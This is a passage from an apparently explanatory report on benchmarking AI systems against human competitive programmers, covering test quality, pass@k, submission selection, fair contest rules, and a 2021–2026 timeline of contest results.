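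Good tests are hard to obtain. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so researchers who copy tests from the site get mostly small ones. In the shop problem, the slow program would pass these small tests. So would a program that stores its totals as 32-bit integers, even though it gives wrong answers once the takings add up to more than about 2.1 billion.

CodeContests also accepted many wrong programs at first. When it had only the tests copied from the web, 62% of the programs that passed were wrong. The AlphaCode team made extra inputs by randomly altering existing ones, ran 30 correct programs on each and kept an input if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. After these changes, 4% of passing programs were wrong, though 46% were either wrong or too slow. The 4% figure is two programs in a sample of 50, so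 the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

These percentages are shares of the programs that passed, so they depend on the model as well as the tests. To see what the tests alone do to a score, let s be the true solve rate and f the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct program, then

reported solve rate = s + (1 − s) × f

Wang, Chen and colleagues found that automatically generated tests for AetherCode accepted 10.1% of wrong programs. With such tests, a machine that solves 20% of problems would appear to solve about 28% (20% + 80% × 10.1%), and nearly three in ten of its apparent successes would be false. A machine that solves 80% would gain only two points, so such tests make weak machines look closer to strong ones than they are.

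Extra attempts make this much worse, because only one wrong program has to pass the tests. With k independent attempts, the chance of that rises from f to 1 − (1 − f)^k. The table assumes the machine always solves 20% of the problems and never solves the rest. The middle row uses the 1.3% rate that *AutoCode* (2025) achieved with generated tests on 720 recent Codeforces problems.

| Wrong programs accepted | Reported solve rate, one attempt | Reported solve rate, ten attempts |
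|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.3% | 21% | 30% |
| 10.1% | 28% | 72% |

In practice, extra attempts have a smaller effect, because a model often repeats the same mistake. But a comparison that gives the model ten attempts and people one will favour the model if the hidden tests are weak.

Bad tests can also lower scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, ran 1.72 million real submissions against the CodeContests tests. For more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. One reason is that about a third of the generated inputs broke the problems' rules, for instance by including a loop in a network that was supposed to have none. The other is that the tests accepted only one right answer. Quan and colleagues estimate that about 30% of Codeforces problems have several right answers and so need a checker, a small program that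 decides whether an answer is valid.

### Building better tests

The simplest solution is to submit programs to the contest's own judge, as Quan and colleagues did. But Codeforces prohibits automated submissions and limits how often people can submit. Official tests are also occasionally wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention a faulty one at the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

AetherCode is the most thorough attempt to test solutions without the official judge. It has 456 problems from olympiads and university contests and more than 30,000 human solutions, with at least five correct and 20 incorrect for each problem. One AI agent wrote programs to generate inputs, and another wrote programs, later reviewed by people, to check that the inputs obeyed the rules. Then 67 experienced contestants wrote more tests to catch the incorrect solutions that still passed. A smaller team, whose members had each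 won at least three ICPC gold medals, reviewed the results and added missing cases. The finished tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one. They average 47 per problem, compared with about 200 in CodeContests, so the number of tests is a poor measure of their quality.

The perfect score is limited evidence, because the experts wrote tests to defeat those particular wrong solutions and machines may make mistakes that aren't in the collection. A stricter check would use wrong programs that the test writers had never seen, including some written by AI. *AutoCode* measured its 1.3% rate on programs written by language models. In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked their judging programs against 15 correct and 15 incorrect human submissions for each problem, plus 15 programs they had deliberately broken.

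Mathematical proof could eventually replace some of this work. *VeriContest* (2026) gives each problem a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that a reference program satisfies it. The proof covers every possible input, but it shows that the program solves the problem only as far as the specification matches the problem. The researchers still used the contest judge to check speed.

### A checklist for accepting a problem set

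- Every problem was first published after the release of the model, and the organiser fixed the harness before seeing any of them.
- No solutions were online when the machine ran, or the machine had no access to the web.
- Experienced contestants have read the nearest older problems that an embedding search turns up, and removed any problem that an old solution would solve.
- At least 100 problems of suitable difficulty remain after the pilot.
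- The hidden tests include inputs of the largest permitted size, and every problem with more than one right answer has a checker.
- For each problem, the tests accept at least 15 correct programs and reject at least 30 wrong ones, including some by AI that the test writers had not seen.
- The organiser has agreed in advance to drop any problem that proves faulty, for people and machine alike, without first looking at how this changes the result.
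- After the run, an expert checks 50 of the machine's passing programs, chosen at random. If none is wrong, the true share of wrong ones is probably below 6%.

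## Setting attempts, computing power and tools

The same model can look weak or strong on the same problems, depending on how many programs it may write and submit. Li and colleagues list three scores for Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on the introductory problems in APPS. With one program per problem, it solved 4%. When it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted one that passed the examples in the problem statement, it solved 23%. When it submitted all 1,000, it solved 25%. The weak tests in APPS inflate these scores. Whether an AI can solve a problem therefore has no definite answer until the number of attempts, the time, the cost and the tools are fixed.

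### How AlphaCode chose ten programs from a million

AlphaCode relied heavily on this kind of selection. It first wrote up to a million programs for each problem. To make them varied, DeepMind had it write half in Python and half in C++. DeepMind also added a random difficulty rating and random topic labels, such as "data structures", to each copy of the problem it was given. Most of these ratings and labels must have been wrong, but the variety seems to have helped.

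The system then ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and threw out those that failed, which was more than 99% of them. For about one problem in ten, no program passed.

On other problems thousands of programs survived, many of them doing the same thing in different ways. A second model therefore generated new test inputs. Nobody knew the right outputs, but the system only had to compare the programs' outputs with each other. It ran up to 8,192 programs on 50 inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then submitted one program from the largest group, one from the next largest and so on, up to a limit of ten. Starting with the largest groups worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

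Li and colleagues found that their best single model solved more problems when it wrote more programs for each one, even though the limit on submissions stayed the same. On one set of 117 problems, it solved 21.0% after writing 1,000 programs per problem and 34.2% after writing a million, a gain of about four percentage points for each tenfold increase.

### Does it matter how many programs the machine throws away?

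Davis saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in AlphaCode's method of generating many programs and filtering them on the problem's examples, though he didn't call it unfair. He expected the number of programs needed to grow exponentially with their length. If a 20-line program takes a million tries and every further 20 lines multiplies that by a million, a 200-line program, which students write in the second year of a computer science degree, takes 10^60. Davis also thought that AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100 if the problem came without examples, whereas people could usually still solve it with a little more work.

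The usual reply is that only submitted programs count, just as contests don't count the drafts that people delete. Li and colleagues limited AlphaCode to ten submissions to imitate the penalty for wrong attempts, and it could choose among its programs using only information that contestants also had. DeepMind described this filtering as a replacement for a contestant's debugging and testing.

This is a good defence of AlphaCode's place in the standings, but it doesn't answer Davis, who asked what would happen with longer programs or without examples. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, Aaronson called the system astounding but passed on a colleague's similar point that the number of tries needed, a million in this case, could grow roughly exponentially with the number of lines. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, agreed in a comment that the growth might be exponential,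 but added that the method might still work for longer programs, because AlphaCode's guesses were far better than random typing and people build long programs out of short parts.

Later models needed far fewer tries. Ficek and colleagues found that the 2026 model GLM-5.2 solved an average of 66% of the problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals with a single program each. It may have seen some of these problems in training, so its score on unseen problems could be lower. Still, Davis's calculation assumed that the quality of each guess would stay the same, and that quality has improved greatly.

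### Counting attempts with pass@k

Researchers usually report the effect of extra attempts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model writes n programs for a problem, of which c turn out to be correct. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k programs that contain only wrong ones.

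Suppose 5 out of 100 programs are correct. For k = 1 the fraction is 95/100, so pass@1 is 5%. For k = 10 most of the factors cancel, which leaves

C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

so pass@10 is about 42%. For k = 50, the number of submissions that the IOI allows, it is about 97%. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures from the same 100 programs.

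Stronger models' pass rates approach 100% with fewer attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 of 200 programs are correct, so pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is nearly 95%.

If 5% of a model's programs are correct, the chance that at least one of ten is correct can be estimated as 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Estimates made this way are too low on average, and the error is larger when they are based on fewer programs. The number of programs behind a score varies. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that the developers of the StarCoder model generated 200 programs per problem with open models but only 20 with models they had to reach through a company's servers.

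The bigger limitation of pass@k is that it counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs passes the hidden tests, whether or not the system could have picked out that program itself. Li and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound, and mainly report how many problems AlphaCode solved when it could submit only ten of the programs it wrote.

Pass@10 also does not quite match a person who has ten submissions, because the ten programs are independent, while a person who fails can learn from the verdict before trying again.

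### GenCorrect, a system that learns from its scores

Ficek and colleagues built this kind of learning into GenCorrect, a procedure that works in rounds. The system that outscored the top contestant on the IOI 2026 problems used GenCorrect.

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the problem in parallel. In the first round it sees only the problem statement, and the prompt tells it to concentrate on one subtask.
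2. The system discards programs that don't compile or are obviously incomplete, and ranks the rest by simple signs of quality, such as whether they have all the usual parts of a C++ program. It takes the top one, then repeatedly adds the program whose text is least like any already chosen, until it has ten. Every other program joins whichever of the ten it most resembles, and the highest-ranked program in each group goes forward.
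3. The system submits these ten programs, and the judge returns each one's score on every subtask.
4. For each subtask, the system keeps the best score so far, just as the IOI does for contestants.
5. In the next round, the model also receives these best scores and four earlier programs. One is the round's top scorer, and the system picks the other three for their overall score or for doing well where points are still missing. The prompt tells the model to choose one unfinished subtask, and allows it to ignore the old programs and start again.

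Five rounds of ten submissions reach the IOI's limit of 50. The table gives average results on IOI 2025 for two Nvidia models that Ficek and colleagues trained further on contest problems. Nano-CC is the smaller model. The maximum score was 600, and a gold medal required 438.3.

| Terms | Programs written per problem | Programs submitted per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 1 | 1 | 291 | 304 |
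| GenCorrect, first round | up to 200 | 10 | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| GenCorrect, all five rounds | up to 1,000 | 50 | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Everything submitted, no feedback | 200 | 200 | 461 | 505 |

With one program per problem, neither model came close to the gold threshold. The four rounds that used feedback added 107.6 points for Nano-CC and 158.1 for Ultra-CC. Ultra-CC passed the threshold after three rounds and Nano-CC passed it after four.

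In the last row, Ultra-CC submitted all 200 of its programs, which breaks the IOI's submission limit, and earned 505 points. The ten programs it chose in the first round earned only 344. The model could already write most of the programs it needed, but the system couldn't tell which ones they were, which suggests that the gains come from better selection. With feedback, the system scored about as well using a quarter of the submissions, though it had to write five times as many programs.

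The gains also depend on the judge's feedback. On the 2025 ICPC problems, which give no partial credit, Ultra-CC went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 after two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a verdict alone gives the model less useful information than subtask scores do.

Human contestants at the IOI can also run programs on their own machines, invent test inputs, see their subtask scores and build on earlier attempts, but they can't write 200 programs at once. The model that Ficek and colleagues used at IOI 2026 generated an average of about 84,000 tokens (fragments of words or code) per answer, including the reasoning, so 1,000 answers come to about 84 million tokens. At the speed they measured in tests, a single GPU, the type of chip that runs such models, would need about 32 hours to generate that many, while a contestant has an average of 100 minutes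 per problem.

Ficek and colleagues met the time limit by using up to 760 GPUs. They also enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs per problem, then ran all of these on 100 test inputs that the model had helped create to choose which ten to submit. They acknowledge that the contestants and the model did not have equal resources.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Testers also have to decide how to word the problem. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite three IOI tasks in nine styles, including a checklist, a set of direct commands, a lesson for a beginner and a competition against other AI solvers. The model then attempted each version nine times. In each attempt, it wrote one program without feedback, which was scored out of 100 under the official IOI rules.

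| Task | Lowest average for any style | Highest average for any style | Average of all 81 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge (2022) | 57.7 (lesson) | 79.4 (competition) | 67.0 |
| Message (2024) | 29.0 (checklist) | 36.3 (competition) | 30.9 |
| Migrations (2025) | 18.7 (definitions first) | 34.2 (direct commands) | 24.9 |

The choice of task mattered more than the prompt style. The average IOI contestant scored 37 or 38 on each of the three tasks. With every prompt style, GPT-5.5 scored higher than that on Prisoner Challenge and lower on the other two. Gold medallists averaged about 77 on Prisoner Challenge, and GPT-5.5 beat that average only with the competition prompt.

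Much of the difference between styles is probably due to chance. Most styles had the same or nearly the same median score on a task, and a few unusual runs produced most of the differences in the averages. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Alarifi and Alam found that style had a significant effect on only one IOI task, Prisoner Challenge, and that result was borderline (p = 0.048). They also used only one prompt per style for each task, so the effect may come from the particular wording.

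No style was best at everything. Direct commands came second for average accuracy on the IOI tasks, but last on two other tasks that measured how large an input the program could handle in one second.

These results are weak evidence of whether GPT-5.5 is better than the contestants. GPT-5.5 had one submission, while the contestants had up to 50 with feedback, and similar help raised the Nvidia models' scores by roughly 180 to 200 points out of 600. But all three tasks are older than GPT-5.5's training cutoff, so it may have seen them in training, and it did best on the oldest.

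Trying nine prompts and reporting the best score also gives the machine extra attempts. A tester should choose the prompt using older problems and keep it fixed during the test.

### Putting people and machines on equal terms

The simplest rule is to give the AI and the humans the same amount of time. Scientific American reported that an experimental AI system attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without tools or internet access. It scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal.

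A time limit doesn't restrict how much work a machine does in parallel. AI systems commonly generate several answers and submit the best, which Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compared to a group of students working separately and handing in only the best solution. The IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate the AI systems' methods, including how much computing power they used.

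More chips can also improve a machine's place in contests that reward speed. DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's contests as if 7,500 of Google's AI chips had been running throughout. AlphaCode's average place would have been in the top 48% with no time penalties and in the top 77% with the maximum penalties. The published figure, the top 54%, partly reflects DeepMind's computing power.

A limit on submissions stops a system from using the hidden tests to choose among its candidate programs. Removing the limit of ten submissions improved AlphaCode's average ranking only modestly, from the top 54% to the top 49%, and raised its average number of submissions per solved problem from 2.4 to 28.8. A system like GenCorrect, which learns from each score, gains more from extra submissions, so the rule should also specify what the judge reveals.

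Neither rule limits the cost. Jeff Lun, a commenter on Aaronson's post, cared only whether AlphaCode found a valid solution in less time and with less energy than a person, even if it needed a million candidates. A spending cap comes close to this standard, and one prediction market has set one at $80.

For the test of working programmers described earlier, the natural cap on spending per problem is the $60 a participant earns for an hour's work on it. That would buy 200 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro at its 2025 cost of 30 cents each. If renting a GPU costs $5 an hour, GenCorrect's 32 GPU-hours per problem would cost $160, so $60 would pay for fewer than two of its five rounds.

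Under a spending cap, a fixed sum buys more each year because prices for the same performance fall quickly. A developer running its own model can also choose what price to put on its chips. The rules should therefore use public prices on the day of the test.

Internet access is harder to equalise. Contests such as the IOI ban it, but working programmers normally have a search engine, documentation and a way to run their code. Both sides can use the web if the problems are unpublished, provided the people don't use it to reach an AI. If the problems are public, both sides should get an offline copy of the documentation.

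A spending cap is the most useful of these rules for comparing machines with working programmers, because an employer choosing between them would have to pay for either. It works best when both sides also get the same one-hour limit and the same tools. One submission, made after the solver's own testing, would be the most realistic, because nobody at work runs a programmer's code against a complete set of hidden tests and reports the score. Allowing three would give people who misread the output format a chance to fix the mistake, and would be fair if the machine got three as well.

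Nobody should help a model once the test begins, because debugging help and hints raised the model's score by about half in jackpal's Advent of Code trial.

The organiser could also record which program the machine would have submitted after spending $1, $10 and $60. If the machine beats the median programmer at all three amounts, the choice of cap hardly matters. If it wins only at $60, anyone betting on a similar test has reason to check the spending rule carefully.

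## What the contests from 2021 to 2026 show

In contests from 2021 to 2026, AI systems competed against contestants, not a random sample of working programmers with the same hour, tools and budget. The conditions for the AI systems also varied widely. Some could submit only one program and couldn't run it first, while others chose their submissions from a thousand or more candidates. The results still narrow down when AI overtook the ordinary programmer. Systems built for contests probably did so almost three years before general-purpose models.

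### Early contest systems, 2021 to 2023

On 12 August 2021, OpenAI held a public programming challenge and entered its Codex model. A couple of thousand people took part, according to Serokell, a software company whose employees came 158th. Entrants had to solve five short Python puzzles as quickly as possible. One entrant's write-up, *Open AI Codex Challenge* (2021), describes a puzzle that required a sorted list of everything a piece of Python code imports. About 830 entrants solved all five puzzles, according to another entrant's post, *OpenAI Codex First Impressions*. Codex came 96th, so it was faster than nearly nine in ten of them.

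That result means much less than AlphaCode's place in the middle of the standings four months later, even though the rank sounds better. The puzzles were easy, the human entrants could use Codex as an assistant, and OpenAI did not reveal how many programs its own entry tried. The ranking also depended on who could get through to the overloaded servers. One entrant needed about an hour to submit anything. iter.ca's *How good is Codex?* attributes its writer's 75th place mostly to working out when to reload the page.

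AlphaCode's ten Codeforces rounds in December 2021 were a much better test, and gave it a rating of 1238. It solved mostly easier problems, though Li and colleagues report that it also solved one rated 1800.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, did far worse than AlphaCode. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a Codeforces rating of 392, below the 5th percentile, based on ten simulated contests with ten attempts per problem. By the rating formula, a contestant at that level would finish ahead of AlphaCode in fewer than one contest in a hundred. Yet GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, so a model could be very capable in general and still be bad at programming contests.

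GPT-4 did better on LeetCode, where it solved 31 of 41 easy problems (76%), 21 of 80 medium ones (26%) and 3 of 45 hard ones (7%). These rates are fairly close to the site's acceptance rates, which are an unreliable human baseline. GPT-4 did badly on Codeforces problems published after its training data ended, so its low Codeforces rating is probably a better guide to how it handled new problems than its LeetCode results.

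In December 2023, Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, a successor to AlphaCode built by further training Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model, on about 15,000 contest problems with 30 million human-written programs. The company's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test on 77 problems from 12 Codeforces rounds, in which the system generated up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and Google DeepMind estimated that it did better than 85% of entrants. It needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million.

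A Codeforces user, Chilli, tracked down the accounts that submitted AlphaCode 2's programs and worked out its results in 11 of the 12 rounds by hand. The results implied a rating of about 1630, which broadly supports the company's claim, but Chilli had doubts about the choice of rounds. All but one of the 12 were in Division 2. The most recent was from June, and the tests took place in October and November, so solutions had been public for months and could have been in the training data. Halfway through one round, the organisers announced that it would not count towards ratings, which probably made many contestants leave.

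Speed also helped AlphaCode 2's rating. In one round, it earned a rating of 2196 for solving the same problems as contestants rated as low as 1640. Subtracting 300 points from its overall rating to allow for all of this would still leave it at 1330, comfortably above the median Codeforces user.

### Reasoning models, 2024 to early 2025

General-purpose models caught up when developers trained them to reason at length. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview, in September 2024. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI describe its results and those of its successors in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

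The evaluation simulated 12 Codeforces rounds held from December 2023 to August 2024, after the models' training data ended. All the rounds were open to Division 1 contestants. A problem counted as solved if any of ten submissions passed the full set of tests. To keep the models from gaining an advantage through speed, each solved problem earned the median score of the people who had solved it after the same number of failed attempts.

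| System | Method | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No lengthy reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | More training in reasoning | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | o1 with further training on programming problems | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi | As above, discarding programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi | Full procedure for choosing submissions | 2214 | 98th |
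| o3, early version | Much more training, with submissions chosen from 1,162 programs by a learned score | 2724 | 99.8th |

A rating's percentile depends on which users are counted. OpenAI puts a rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, while LiveCodeBench Pro (Zheng et al.) puts 804 at about the 29th. But o1-preview's rating of 1258 is above the median on either scale.

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it competed under the same conditions as the contestants. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. If it had picked its 50 submissions per problem at random, it would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, so it had written much better programs than the ones it picked.

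The early o3 needed a less elaborate procedure. OpenAI later had it write 1,024 programs for each of the same six problems and submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 396. El-Kishky and colleagues noticed that o3 had learned to check a fast program by writing a simple, slow one and comparing their answers. In the shop problem, for example, the slow program that adds up every day's takings would show whether the running totals were right. The check is useful because the slow program is easy to write correctly and only has to handle small inputs.

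o3's success did not closely follow how hard the problems were for people. On one problem rated 2900, 690 of its 1,162 programs were correct, but on another rated 1700, only 9 were. Someone who had tested o3 with a single program on the second problem would almost certainly have concluded that it was worse than an average contestant.

### The hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro

In June 2025, four months after OpenAI published these results, Zheng and colleagues reported that the best models solved no problem rated above 3000, the level they classed as hard. They classed problems rated up to 2000 as easy and those in between as medium. Each model wrote one program per problem and could not run it.

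| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating | Share of contestants rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83% | 53% | 0% | 2116 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 25% | 0% | 1992 | 2.3% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 17% | 0% | 1777 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56% | 10% | 0% | 1442 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 37% | 1% | 0% | 992 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 592 | 83% |

The published percentages fit a test with 71 easy and 71 medium problems, which would give the 53% a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

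Zheng and colleagues concluded that models were still significantly worse than the best people, and that the models' success was "largely driven by implementation precision and tool augmentation, not superior reasoning". The first conclusion was right for models working under these conditions. The second rests mainly on a comparison of 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer errors in turning an algorithm into code.

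That comparison shows that o3-mini and people with similar ratings failed for different reasons, but it can't show that o3-mini reasoned worse overall. Both samples contained 125 failures, so if the model made fewer coding errors, it had to make more errors of other kinds. And because the people had similar ratings, they were about as successful as the model. Some of o3-mini's failures were also easy to prevent. Its programs failed the examples in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the people's did, unsurprisingly, since people could run their programs and it couldn't.

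The test conditions also affected the ratings greatly. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with a terminal and several attempts, about 600 points above the 2116 that Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini-high. When they allowed o4-mini-medium ten attempts, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334, and they guessed that tools explained most of the remaining gap. Ten attempts still produced no solution to any hard problem. In OpenAI's simulation, however, the early o3 had solved three problems rated above 3000 when it could run its code and choose ten submissions from more than a thousand programs. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is only rough.

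None of this affects the comparison with ordinary programmers. By the rating formula, the median Codeforces user of November 2024 would have about one chance in 66,000 of solving a problem rated 3000. The result for o3-mini is more relevant. It did better than 95% of contestants at a cost of 8 cents per problem, using a single program that it could not run.

Later models score higher on LiveCodeBench Pro. Ficek and colleagues found that, with one program per problem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 78% and GLM-5.2 solved 84%. They give only overall scores, which don't show how many of the hard problems each model solved. Ficek and colleagues kept the benchmark's problems out of their own models' training data, but other developers may not have, and many of the problems had been public for a year or more.

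### The world finals of 2025

By mid-2025, general-purpose models could also score at medal level on old olympiad problems. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared their results with past medal thresholds and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won one silver and five bronze medals at past IOIs, and that o4-mini-high would have won gold at the ICPC World Finals. Those problems could have been in the models' training data, so results from new contests are better evidence.

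The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July were the first of these. OpenAI's model entered the heuristic division, which did not test it on algorithmic problems. It worked alone for ten hours and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* puts his winning margin at about 9.5%. OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division, where its models were not yet good enough to compete, according to Understanding AI.

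AI systems did much better at IOI 2025, where the problems are easier than in AtCoder's finals. An OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. A year earlier, o1-ioi had finished just below the middle of the field. OpenAI said it had not trained the 2025 system specially for the contest.

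In September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems of the ICPC World Finals, which no human team did. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest after nine submissions. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the models could run their programs but had no internet access. The fourth-placed human team won a gold medal with nine problems, so GPT-5's 11 would also have earned gold. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached the gold-medal level.

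An AI agent next won a live heuristic contest, the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. The agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, combined several leading models. It found an algorithm that beat the one the problem setters had in mind. The field was weaker than at the world finals.

### AtCoder and the IOI in 2026

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder World Tour Finals in the summer of 2026 and won both divisions. AtCoder ran the match as an official exhibition alongside the human contest, which OpenAI sponsored. The organisers chose a problem for the heuristic division that was meant to favour people, but Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

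The algorithm division took place the next day. The finalists were the 12 people with the best results in AtCoder's Grand Contests over the previous year. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, the page for a parallel contest with the same problems, confirms that the final lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* gives five hours for the year before.

OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored the maximum of 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300 for solving three problems. None of the finalists solved problem C or problem E.

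When OpenAI tested the system on earlier AtCoder contests, it usually solved every problem in less than an hour. In this contest, it had still not solved problems D and E after two hours, despite several attempts. Problem D took about three hours in total. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said his team had never come across AtCoder problems nearly as hard as these two. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, released that week, with a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. It had no internet access. He said the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

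IOI 2026 followed in Tashkent from 9 to 15 August. Nearly 400 people competed, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026), and Xu Qiwen of China had the top score of 498.27 out of 600. Nvidia's system scored 535.4 on the same problems in an unofficial, unsupervised live run.

Nvidia had prepared its system specifically for this contest. Ficek and colleagues compressed the model to fit more attempts into the time limit. This made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered its average score for single programs on the IOI 2025 problems from 59% to 53%. After the contest, they ran their standard procedure on the 2026 problems five more times. The scores averaged 522 and ranged from 495 to 546, so the worst run would have finished just behind Xu. Nvidia's system was probably better than the best contestant on these problems, but it was not certain to win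 on a single attempt.

### When AI passed each human standard

The table dates each result by the contest or the model's release, because papers often appear months later. The early o3 is dated by its paper instead, because OpenAI tested it before release. "Earliest" means the first result that meets the standard if taken at face value. "Latest" means the first that still meets it after generous allowance for the doubts described above. A general-purpose model is one not built for contests, although it may have had some help in choosing what to submit.

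| Human standard | Any AI system, earliest | Any AI system, latest | General-purpose model, earliest | General-purpose model, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Codeforces user | December 2021 (AlphaCode) | December 2023 (AlphaCode 2) | September 2024 (o1-preview) | January 2025 (o3-mini) |
| Median entrant in a Codeforces round | December 2021 (AlphaCode, with unlimited submissions) | December 2023 (AlphaCode 2) | December 2024 (o1) | January 2025 (o3-mini) |
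| Median working programmer | December 2021 (AlphaCode) | January 2025 (o3-mini) | 2024 (GPT-4 in LeetCode contests) | January 2025 (o3-mini) |
| Gold medallist at the IOI or ICPC | February 2025 (o3) | August 2025 (OpenAI at the IOI) | February 2025 (o3) | August 2025 (OpenAI at the IOI) |
| Best contestants in the world | September 2025 (OpenAI at the ICPC) | Summer 2026 (OpenAI at AtCoder) | September 2025 (OpenAI at the ICPC) | Summer 2026 (OpenAI at AtCoder) |

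AlphaCode ranked below the median entrant when limited to ten submissions per problem and slightly above with no limit. The second result counts because Codeforces allows unlimited submissions, but a margin of about one percentage point over ten contests could easily be luck. The evidence that AlphaCode beat the median user is stronger, since its rating put it in the top 28% of recent users, but a rating two standard errors lower would be below the 2024 median. AlphaCode 2 had a large enough lead to place it clearly above both the median entrant and the median user.

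The earliest date for general-purpose models depends on whether they are compared with users or with entrants, who are a stronger group. OpenAI's o1-preview had almost the same rating as AlphaCode, well above the median user's but close to the median entrant's. The full o1, released in December 2024, was rated about 400 points higher.

Every date for the median working programmer is an inference. Whether AlphaCode had already passed that person in 2021 depends on how much difference contest practice makes. The 2024 date for general-purpose models relies on Hou and Ji's finding that GPT-4 beat 90% of entrants in most LeetCode contests. GPT-4's poor results on new Codeforces problems make this the weakest date in the table.

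January 2025 is a much safer date. To match o3-mini, the median working programmer would have to solve about 78% of LiveCodeBench Pro's easy problems, some of which are rated as high as 2000. People would do a good deal better with an hour per problem and the chance to run programs than they do in a contest, but it would still be surprising if half of all working programmers could do as well as the top 5% of contestants, most of whom practise. The programmer who beat three models on Advent of Code in December 2024 is not a counterexample, because that test left out reasoning models.

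### Why general-purpose models were later

The gap between contest systems and general-purpose models was widest for the lower standards. By the earliest dates, a contest system passed the median Codeforces user in December 2021, and a general-purpose model did so 33 months later. A bet that AI would pass the median user by 2022 would therefore have won if it was worded as "an AI system" and lost if it was worded as "a model that anyone can use".

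Part of the reason is that DeepMind trained AlphaCode on contest problems, while GPT-4's developers aimed for a model that could do many things. In 2023, Google DeepMind attributed the poor contest results of generally available systems to how much mathematics and reasoning a contest problem requires before anyone can write the code.

Selecting which programs to submit was at least as important. AlphaCode had a harness to filter out its mistakes, whereas people who used GPT-4 normally got one answer and had to find the mistakes themselves. In OpenAI's results for o1-ioi, for example, extra training on programming problems raised o1's rating by 134 points, and choosing the submissions carefully added another 407. Most of the second gain came from discarding programs that failed the examples in the problem statement.

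Reasoning models took over much of this work. A model that tests its program against a slow version before answering does part of what AlphaCode's harness did, so o3 could outscore o1-ioi by 510 points without a procedure designed for contests. But o3 still used a learned score to choose among 1,162 programs, which an ordinary user could not have done. The single-program results for o3-mini are therefore better evidence of what the public could use in early 2025.

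Specialisation still helps systems that fall short of a standard. On IOI 2025, contest training raised the average single-program score of Ficek and colleagues' smaller model, Nano-CC, from 130 points to 291, and GenCorrect then took the model past the gold threshold. GLM-5.2, a much stronger general-purpose model, missed gold with an average single-program score of about 396. At AtCoder in 2026, however, a model comparable to one on general release beat everyone with only a small harness.

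## Benchmarks built from real software work

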